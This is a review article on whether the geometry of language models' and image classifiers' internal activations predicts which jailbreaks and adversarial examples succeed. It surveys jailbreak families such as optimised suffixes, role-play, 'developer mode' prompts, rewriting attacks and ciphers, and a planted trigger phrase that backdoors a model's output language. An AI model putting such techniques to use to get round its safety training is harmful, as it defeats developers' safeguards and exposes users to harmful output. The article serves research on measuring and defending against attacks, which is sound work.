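# Predicting jailbreaks and adversarial inputs from a model's internal representations

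## Attacks, activations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. An attack is an input built to make the output go wrong, such as a photograph of a truck that an image classifier labels as a car, or a request that a chatbot answers although its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers mostly find these inputs by trial and error or automated search. Some researchers now argue that the geometry of the network's internal numbers determines which attacks succeed. Judging this claim requires some vocabulary from adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks, and from interpretability, which studies what networks compute internally.

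### From prompt to activation

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write down what each layer then does in two lines. If xᵢ is the list at position i, the layer computes

yᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

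and hands xᵢ′ to the next layer. The first line, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. The second, a small feed-forward network, works on each position by itself. Both steps only add to what is already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and position is an activation: a list of d numbers, which one can also treat as a point in a d-dimensional space. After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token it knows, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

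A 200-token prompt produces more than 6,000 activations in a 32-layer model, so researchers have to choose which to study. Most choose those at the last token of the prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the only position with access to the whole input, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The model also computes the first token of its reply at this position. The paper studies an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted trigger, a short Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch, though it also damaged the model's other abilities.

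In a chat model, the last few tokens of the prompt belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These tokens carry less of the request's subject matter, which *COSMIC* (2025) gives as a further reason to measure activations there. The choice of layer varies more. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) uses the activation four-fifths of the way through the network because it gave the best predictions, while *Risk and Refusal* (2026) records the activation at the last prompt token after every layer. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the end of the prompt may be too early. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also averages activations over the whole reasoning trace.

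### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that alters the network's output but not the true answer. For a classifier f, an original input x and a size limit ε, an altered input x′ is adversarial if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), but a person would give both inputs the same label. A typical limit for images lets each pixel change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker with access to the network can repeatedly calculate and apply the tiny adjustment that most increases its error.

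A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why jailbreaks are harder to study than adversarial images. In image attacks, a limit on the size of the change stands in for the condition that the correct answer stays the same. Jailbreaks have no such condition, because the developer regards a harmful reply as a failure whatever the prompt was, so the attacker may rewrite the entire prompt. Text is also discrete, so an attacker cannot change a token by a tiny amount, and Rando and colleagues describe automated search over tokens as close to random search. Success is also harder to measure. A program can check whether an image was misclassified, but whether a reply is harmful is a judgement, which researchers now usually delegate to another language model. A prompt that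 asks a model to repeat harmful text would meet many definitions of a jailbreak but reveal nothing of interest.

Any geometric account of attacks has to consider how far they move the activations. A slight change to an image usually starts as a slight change in the activations, so linear approximations may work. They are less likely to work for a jailbreak, which can replace nearly the whole prompt and move the activations to a very different region.

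### Features as directions

People can seldom interpret the individual numbers in an activation. Interpretability researchers describe activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) could not settle on a strict definition of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of much of this vocabulary. They considered counting any function of the input, or only the properties people can understand. Their working definition was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

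Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. For example, in an invented network whose activations have only two numbers, "French" might point along (1, 0) and "about law" along (0, 1). A French legal text with strengths 3 and 4 would then have the activation 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4).

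The projection of an activation onto a direction is how far the activation extends along that direction. If the direction has length 1, the projection is the sum of the products of matching entries, so projecting (3, 4) onto the "French" direction (1, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction. It equals the projection divided by the activation's length, here 3 / 5 = 0.6. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 6 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.6.

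Researchers can also edit an activation along a direction. For example, subtracting the "French" part of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues call this directional ablation. If the model behaves differently afterwards, that is stronger evidence that its computation depends on the direction than a correlation between projection and behaviour would be.

### Superposition and interference

In two dimensions, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. Large networks also have too few dimensions to give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta that has activations of 4,096 numbers and must choose among more than 128,000 tokens. Superposition means storing more features than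 there are dimensions, along directions that cannot all be at right angles.

A model can store more features than it has dimensions because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and because most features are absent from any given input. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks with five features and two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

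The price is interference: when one feature is active, the readings of others shift. Write vⱼ for the direction of feature j, with length 1, and aⱼ for its strength. Projecting an activation h onto vⱼ gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every feature i other than j.

Feature j's reading is thus its own strength plus the strengths of all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with j. The overlap vⱼ · vᵢ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, and it is zero when they are at right angles.

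The invented network can also have a third feature, "poem", along (0.6, 0.8). A French text of strength 3 with no law in it has the activation (3, 0), so its "poem" reading is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, although there is no poem. Filtering out readings below 2 would remove this error, but the French legal text has a reading of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A poem of strength 5 alone would produce the same activation, (3, 4), so the later layers receive identical numbers in both cases. Ordinary inputs rarely contain such combinations, but Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can search for inputs that activate features together in ways natural data never does.

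Interference also complicates measurement. Elhage and colleagues warn that an input may have high cosine similarity to known examples of deception only because unrelated features overlap with the ones of interest.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The directions were given in the invented network, but in a real one researchers have to find them. A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled inputs. A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and it predicts that a property is present if the activation's projection onto the direction exceeds the threshold. Kulumba and colleagues trained such probes on pairs of French and English sentences, one probe for each layer. The probes worked at every layer on ordinary French text. On text with the Latin trigger, they predicted English through much of the middle and later network, even though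 the model was about to write French and the signal responsible was demonstrably present in those layers. The most likely explanation is that the signal ran along directions the probes did not cover, but the "French" direction was poorly defined in those layers, so the exact geometry is uncertain. A negative result from a probe therefore does not show that the information is missing.

Unlike a probe, which can find only what its builder thought to label, a sparse autoencoder starts without labels. Researchers train this second network to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. If the superposition picture is right, the entries should be close to the model's own features, and people can name them by looking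 at the inputs that activate each one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this technique to break down refusal directions, the differences between a model's average activations on prompts it should decline and on benign ones. Because the reconstruction is always approximate, Stevinson and colleagues avoided both probes and sparse autoencoders and worked mainly on the final layer of classifiers, where the weights give one direction per class.

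### Access and the main families of jailbreak

All of these measurements require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. Most users of commercial chatbots have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also recognises grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. An attacker with only black-box access to a closed model can still develop a prompt on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one. An attack that succeeds on a model or prompt it was not made for is said to transfer.

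Families of jailbreak differ in what the attacker varies. Optimised suffixes are strings that a search program appends to a request, and they often look like gibberish. The program usually scores each candidate by how likely it makes the model to begin its reply affirmatively. The search typically uses the model's gradients and so needs white-box access, although some versions use random search or a stand-in model instead. Role-play prompts ask the model to adopt a persona or enter a fiction in which refusing would be out of character. In rewriting attacks, an attacker model proposes versions of a request, a judge scores the target's replies, and the attacker model revises the request. These attacks need only query access. Encodings disguise the request in a cipher or a little-used language that the model can follow but that its safety training covered thinly.

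Actual attacks tend to combine these families. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies and gave each method as many labels as it needed, because a single label hid the combinations. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers attacking deployed systems, and 19 of them used ciphers. Comparisons between families are fragile, since Hong and colleagues found that leaving out a single method could reverse which category did better, and that a low success rate sometimes meant only that the model had failed to carry out the disguised task.

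### The claim about geometry

A familiar explanation attributes jailbreaks to gaps and conflicts in a model's training, without reference to internal directions. Safety training doesn't cover every kind of input, so a request written in cipher can get through. A prompt can also bring a model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. Angell and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They hypothesise that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how a model represents its prompt, which would mean that models with similar representations are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Stevinson and colleagues make a more exact argument about image classifiers. In their account, correlations in the training data constrain how features are arranged, which determines how the features interfere with one another and therefore which perturbations succeed. They add that superposition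 is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so attacks may have other causes too.

Behavioural evidence indicates that which jailbreaks work on a model depends partly on something inside that particular network. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small language models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets, and gave two copies of each the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. These rates correlated at 0.984 between two copies of the same pretrained model, 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data. Much of the pattern is therefore common to all the models, but a good part is specific to the individual pretraining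 run, and repeating the safety training barely changes it.

Internal geometry is an obvious candidate for that part, but the comparison measured refusals, not activations. The result also fits awkwardly with the idea that the data largely determines how features are arranged. If it did, two runs on the same data should fail much more alike than two runs on different data, but the difference here is about 0.03. Small language models may not respond to jailbreaks the way image classifiers respond to altered pixels.

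The hypothesis is that the arrangement of directions inside a model determines which attacks work on it. If so, someone with the weights and a list of candidate prompts should be able to predict which prompts will succeed before the model generates any text, and should do so more accurately than someone with only the prompts and their record on other models.

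## What it means to predict that an attack will work

Researchers make at least five different claims when they say that a model's internal geometry predicts attacks, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. They may mean that the geometry explains afterwards why an attack succeeded, that it separates successes from failures among known kinds of attack, that it does the same for new kinds, that it shows where a model is weak before any attack exists, or that changing it changes whether an attack succeeds.

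### Five claims about geometry and success

Explaining why past attacks worked is the least demanding task. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, took jailbreaks that had already worked and looked for the smallest internal change that would bring the refusal back. At each step they picked one token and one sparse-autoencoder feature, and reset that feature to its value in the plain request, which the model had refused. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took about six edits on average to make the model begin its reply as it had when refusing. For a prompt that put the model in a fictional "developer mode", two edits were enough. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests about code.

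The edits changed the output, which is evidence about causes. But Kumar and Ahuja studied only successful jailbreaks, and failed ones may suppress the same features just as much. Their explanations can't be used for prediction until someone tests them on failures too.

Predicting whether an attack will work requires data on both successful and failed attempts, with activations recorded before the model answers. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods on five open-weight models. They trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed from the activation at the last prompt token. On attempts not used in training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

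Those test attempts came from the same methods as the training attempts. To test the probes on an unseen kind of attack, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. A Mistral model with little safety training was the exception. The study supports forecasts for known kinds of attack much better than forecasts for new ones.

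To predict from the model alone whether an attack will work, researchers have to measure the geometry of its internal representations on inputs that contain no attack, and commit to a prediction before running any attacks. Angell and colleagues came close, since they compared pairs of models using only harmless prompts, but their forecasts also used each jailbreak's results against one model in the pair. Claims of this kind need to be tested on many models as well as many prompts, and Angell and colleagues' 380 ordered pairs came from only 20 models in three families.

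Testing whether geometry controls the outcome requires an intervention, which can fail even when the geometry predicts the outcome well. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Under a weakened version of the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. A single direction in the model's activations separated the refusals from the compliant cases moderately well, but pushing activations along that direction under the full attack restored at most 7% of refusals.

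A successful intervention can mislead too. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how a small model either declined or made something up when it could not answer a question. On Qwen3-1.7B, pushing activations along any of three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, turned most invented answers into replies that opened like refusals. Only about a third became real refusals, and forcing the model to write the opening words produced the same share. An intervention therefore needs to be compared with other directions and with simpler ways of producing the same words.

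### Scoring a prediction

Most predictors give each input a score, not a yes or no. The usual measure of their quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Suppose two successful attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every success above every failure give 1.

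AUROC does not depend on how often attacks succeed, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs succeed, and a predictor catches 90 of them but also flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Then 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. On a test set with 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, the same predictor would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95% would be correct. Kirch and colleagues balanced their data this way, although the median attack method succeeded only 2% to 26% of the time, depending on the model.

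Whether 15% is good enough depends on the use. An attacker who chose prompts this way would succeed 15 times as often as one who picked at random. A developer who blocked every flagged input would block more than five that posed no threat for each one that did. *TuCo* (2025) makes such false alarms easier to see by reporting, alongside AUROC, the share of successful jailbreaks its measure catches while flagging no more than 5% of other prompts.

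Some studies instead report how much of the variation in outcomes a statistical model explains. Some of the explained variation may come from measured features, such as a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction. The rest may come from giving each prompt and each suffix its own adjustment, which captures how easy that prompt is or how strong that suffix is, even if nobody knows why. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a regression on adversarial suffixes, features alone explained 69% of the variation on Qwen 2.5 3B and 19% on Llama 3.2 1B, and that adding these adjustments raised the figures to 84% and 66%. Only the measured features can help predict whether a new suffix will work on a new prompt, because nobody can estimate their adjustments before trying them.

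### What a geometric predictor has to beat

A probe on the last prompt token may only be detecting wording that a much simpler program could find in the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this in probes that separate malicious from harmless prompts, a different task from predicting whether a jailbreak will work. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

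Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B that had scored 99.5% on the original prompts classified only 20.6% of the rewrites as harmless. When the language model also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%.

Kazei's remedy is to credit a probe only with its margin over the best prediction from the text alone. For predicting whether a model would decline a question or answer it wrongly, the margin was 16.3 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 on Qwen3-1.7B. On Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2, within the variation between test splits. These margins slightly overstate the probes' advantage, because Kazei reports the best result from any layer but had only four text baselines to choose from.

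Recognising the attack method is another shortcut a probe could use. In Kirch and colleagues' data, the median method succeeded 4% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and the best one 40%. A probe that only recognised the method could therefore classify many attempts correctly, without any information about why the same method works on one request and fails on another. It would also do badly on methods it had never seen, as their probes did. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features, but that would produce the same result, so the test on unseen methods can't distinguish between the two explanations.

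Researchers can control for the identity of the prompt by giving the baseline the same information. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting priorities, compares its readings of activations with the rate of violations among other responses to the same prompt. Researchers can also hold the attack fixed. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* used the same weakened attack on all 70 requests, so recognising the attack could not help predict whether it would work. The best single direction had an AUROC of 0.727, and a full probe reached 0.85. These figures are probably somewhat high, since the direction was the best of more than 100 combinations of layer and position on a small sample. The activations also came from the first tokens of the reply, so the prediction was made after the model had begun to answer.

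Another option is to build matched pairs, as *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does for attacks hidden in files that an AI agent reads. It pairs each attacked conversation with a clean one that differs only in the text at the point of the attack, so a probe can't use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart.

The model's first output token may be the hardest baseline to beat, because the model predicts it from the same position that most probes read. A probe on a late layer may therefore detect little more than whether the reply is about to open with a refusal. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would open with "I can't" predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.764.

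*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) predicted jailbreak success by comparing the model's scores for words typical of complying with its scores for words typical of refusing. Across 720 attempts on four models with three attacks, the AUROC was 0.680 before the first token and 0.771 over the first five. A keyword check for refusals reached 0.748. These pooled figures combine very different results. For one suffix attack, the AUROC before the first token was 0.511 on Qwen 2.5 7B, barely better than guessing, and 0.935 on Llama 3.1 8B, where only five of 60 attempts succeeded.

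### Deciding whether an attack worked

All of these scores compare predictions with a record of which attacks worked, and that record is hard to get right. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared. The second, measurement validity, requires the prompts and the judge to capture what the study intends to measure.

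Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a failure of coherence is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which varying the model's sampling settings scored 0.89 and an optimised-suffix attack scored 0.31. The first method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the second had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also sent Llama 2 7B a set of requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random sampling setting, and counted a success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, with a somewhat different judge.

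An attack thus has a probability of success, which also depends on the sampling settings and the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Researchers have to decide which quantity to predict. Angell and colleagues sampled ten replies to each input and recorded both the average and the highest harmfulness score. The number of attempts can change which attack looks better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found that a rewriting attack's success rate on the model Vicuna was 32 percentage points higher than a fiction-based attack's. It was 50 points lower once they allowed each attack up to five replies and limited the rewriting attack to a single line of search. Combining attacks also raises the success rate, because different attacks succeed on different prompts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026)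 reports that the success rate on Mistral 7B was 19 to 28 percentage points higher for three templates together than for the best one alone.

The choice of judge changes the measured success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a request into a little-used language. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. The attack ranked first of eight under the refusal check and last under the language model. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

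Language models are not dependable judges either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with 6,642 human labels and finds accuracy close to chance. For one judge on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. These results describe difficult cases, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easily judged plain refusals. Ball and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time in their own setting.

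A judge can also distort a comparison while being equally accurate on both sides. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge accepts) × α + (share of failures it accepts) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate, 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still be 0.46 and 0.60 if the judge accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack method. The same errors can mislead a geometric predictor. If a judge tends to mistake garbled replies for harmful ones, a probe trained on its labels will partly learn which prompts produce garbled replies.

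The requests themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests behind the 88% figure, the same requests they had used in their own resampling test. The requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A model that answers a borderline or allowed request has not necessarily failed, and its activations may correctly show nothing harmful.

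## Overlapping features as a cause of adversarial examples in image classifiers

The claim that geometry determines which attacks work is easier to test on image classifiers than on chatbots, because an attack's success is easy to check and the class directions are known. Researchers can calculate from the weights which perturbations should fool a network, then run a standard attack and compare its perturbations with the predicted ones.

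### The argument from superposition

The argument that superposition makes networks vulnerable has three steps:

1. Networks store features in superposition, so the features interfere with one another.
2. An attacker can change many features slightly, so that many small interferences add up to a large error.
3. The overlaps between directions therefore determine which perturbations work.

Some classifiers have more features than dimensions. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image network, computes scores for 1,000 classes from an activation of 512 numbers. The steps in the argument about the attacker need more support.

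Elhage and colleagues first argued in 2022 that overlapping features, or superposition, can cause adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. Without superposition, the reconstructed strength of the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only the first input matters. With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number, so an attacker can also change the reconstructed strength through the other inputs.

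Many small overlaps can add up to a large effect. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 99 others, and an attacker can change the input to each of these 100 features by 0.05. Changing only the feature's own input moves its reading by 0.05. Changing all 100 inputs moves it by 0.05 + 99 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.545, almost eleven times as much.

To test this, Elhage and colleagues varied how often each feature was present, which controls how much superposition a network learns. Each attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They were hesitant to extend this result to real networks because other good theories of adversarial examples did not involve superposition. But they noted that someone defending a "superposition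 maximalist stance" could also use superposition to explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate and easier to interpret, and perhaps why attacks transfer between networks.

### The best perturbation, derived from the directions

Stevinson and colleagues turned the last step of the argument into a formula. In the simplest version of their task, each number in the input x is the evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into an activation h with fewer numbers than there are classes, and then computes a score z for each class c:

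h = Wₑx

z꜀ = w꜀ · h

The matrix Wₑ is the encoder. Its column vᵢ is the direction that input i adds to the activation, and w꜀ is the network's readout direction for class c.

To turn an input of source class s into one that the network assigns to target class t, the attacker has to raise the difference zₜ − zₛ. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes this difference by

(wₜ − wₛ) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

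where Wₑᵀ is the transposed encoder, which carries a direction in activation space back to the input. For a perturbation of fixed length, this product is largest when δ points the same way as the vector beside it. The best perturbation is therefore proportional to the transposed encoder times the difference between the target and source vectors:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

Entry i of this perturbation is proportional to vᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ). An input that carries evidence for a third class should therefore change too, unless its direction overlaps equally with the target and the source.

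For example, suppose four classes in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), used for both writing and reading. Neighbouring directions are at right angles, but classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4. To move an input from class 1 to class 2, the attacker uses the difference (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, in order. The attack should therefore lower the evidence for classes 1 and 4 and raise the evidence for classes 2 and 3, all by the same amount.

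With a step of 0.1, the input (0.6, 0.35, 0, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.45, 0.1, 0). The activation moves from (0.6, 0.25) to (0.4, 0.45).

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Score before | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| Evidence after | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Score after | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.40 | −0.45 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs class 2. Half of the shift comes from the inputs for classes 3 and 4. These inputs are irrelevant to whether class 1 has more evidence than class 2, but they affect the output because the network has no separate place to store them.

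With four dimensions, the network could give every class its own direction at right angles to the rest, so each score would equal the evidence for its class. The most effective perturbation of the same length, 0.2, would change only the first two inputs, giving roughly (0.46, 0.49, 0, 0.1). The network would switch to class 2, which would be correct because class 2 would then have the most evidence. An adversarial example requires the scores to rank the classes differently from the evidence, which cannot happen when the scores equal the evidence.

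### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations given by this formula with those found by projected gradient descent, a standard attack that builds a perturbation through many small adjustments. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for networks with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions.

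This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because a high similarity was almost certain. The formula holds for any linear network, with or without overlap, and the attack follows a gradient built from the same differences between class vectors. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are a harder test. At 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.79 for a method that estimates gradients from small trial changes and 0.55 for a random search.

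Changing the amount of compression tests the role of overlap more directly. When the activation had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example, as the argument about four dimensions implies. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. At the same ratio of classes to dimensions, the networks with five dimensions were more accurate under attack than those with two, except when there was no compression, so accuracy did not depend on the ratio alone.

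Stevinson and colleagues also kept one class's representation at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This supports the idea that attacks change seemingly irrelevant inputs because features overlap.

The formula has a further consequence for transfer. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, and so leaves the best perturbation unchanged. Two networks with the same arrangement of directions should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks, even if their individual activations look nothing alike. To vary the arrangement, Stevinson and colleagues changed which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. They then compared networks trained from different random starting points:

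| Training data | Similarity of overlaps, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All classes linked in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Here the geometry separates attacks that transfer between networks from those that do not, which is a more demanding test than matching a gradient. The data changed along with the geometry, but all the networks within a row had the same kind of data, so sharing that kind of data was not enough for attacks to transfer. Networks with independent inputs solved the same task equally well but had different weaknesses.

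### Tests in vision transformers

Photographs don't come with a number for each class, so the formula doesn't apply directly to real classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues instead asked whether overlap predicts an attack's side effects. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, using the same kind of attention as a language model.

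Two lists were compared for each successful attack. The first recorded how much the change in the pixels raised or lowered each class's score. The second recorded how much each class's direction overlaps with the difference between the target and source directions, which can be calculated from the last layer's weights without running an attack. Both lists left out the source and target classes, since the attack changes their scores by design.

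On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the average correlation between the lists fell from 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions to 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. Two other kinds of network showed the same decline. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation fell less steeply, from 0.61 to 0.34. In one CIFAR-10 case, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

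The correlation at two dimensions is high partly because there are so few dimensions. An activation with only two numbers has few ways to move from one class to another, so it tends to move roughly along the difference between them, which changes the other scores too. The correlation also describes only the shape of successful attacks, and does not show which images an attacker can get misclassified or how large a change that would take.

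Most real networks have no such bottleneck, but training can produce a similar effect. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to confine activations to fewer dimensions. In transformers with 384-dimensional activations and no added bottleneck, raising the penalty reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap can therefore shape attacks even on networks that nominally have enough dimensions to avoid it. The experiment concerned the form of the attacks and did not show that networks with more weight decay were easier to fool.

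The link between data and geometry is less certain. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged their class directions similarly, with "cat" near "dog", for example. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on more than 14 million images, the ten directions ended up about equally far apart and in a different order each time. They suggest this happened because the pretrained network made almost no mistakes, so no pair of classes was harder to tell apart than another. Predicting attacks on such a network would require measuring its directions, since they could not be inferred from the data.

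### Whether more robust networks have less overlap

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether overlap between features makes networks vulnerable and whether making networks robust changes the overlap. They used small reconstruction networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, similar to those of Elhage and colleagues. They first trained 30 networks, varying how often features were absent from the data. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

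Gorton and Lewis then kept the data the same and used adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training set. The resulting networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was twice that in the robust one. But many of the robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. They suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, and the dip for opposite pairs is consistent with that.

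Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input's length.

To test real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of various sizes. Nobody can count the true features in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and measured how accurately they could reconstruct those activations from a fixed number of dictionary entries. The activations of more robust models were consistently easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other cause.

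Activations that are easier to rebuild may have more interference. Activations that vary along only a few dimensions should be easy to rebuild, and in the weight-decay experiment of Stevinson and colleagues, confining activations to fewer dimensions went with more interference.

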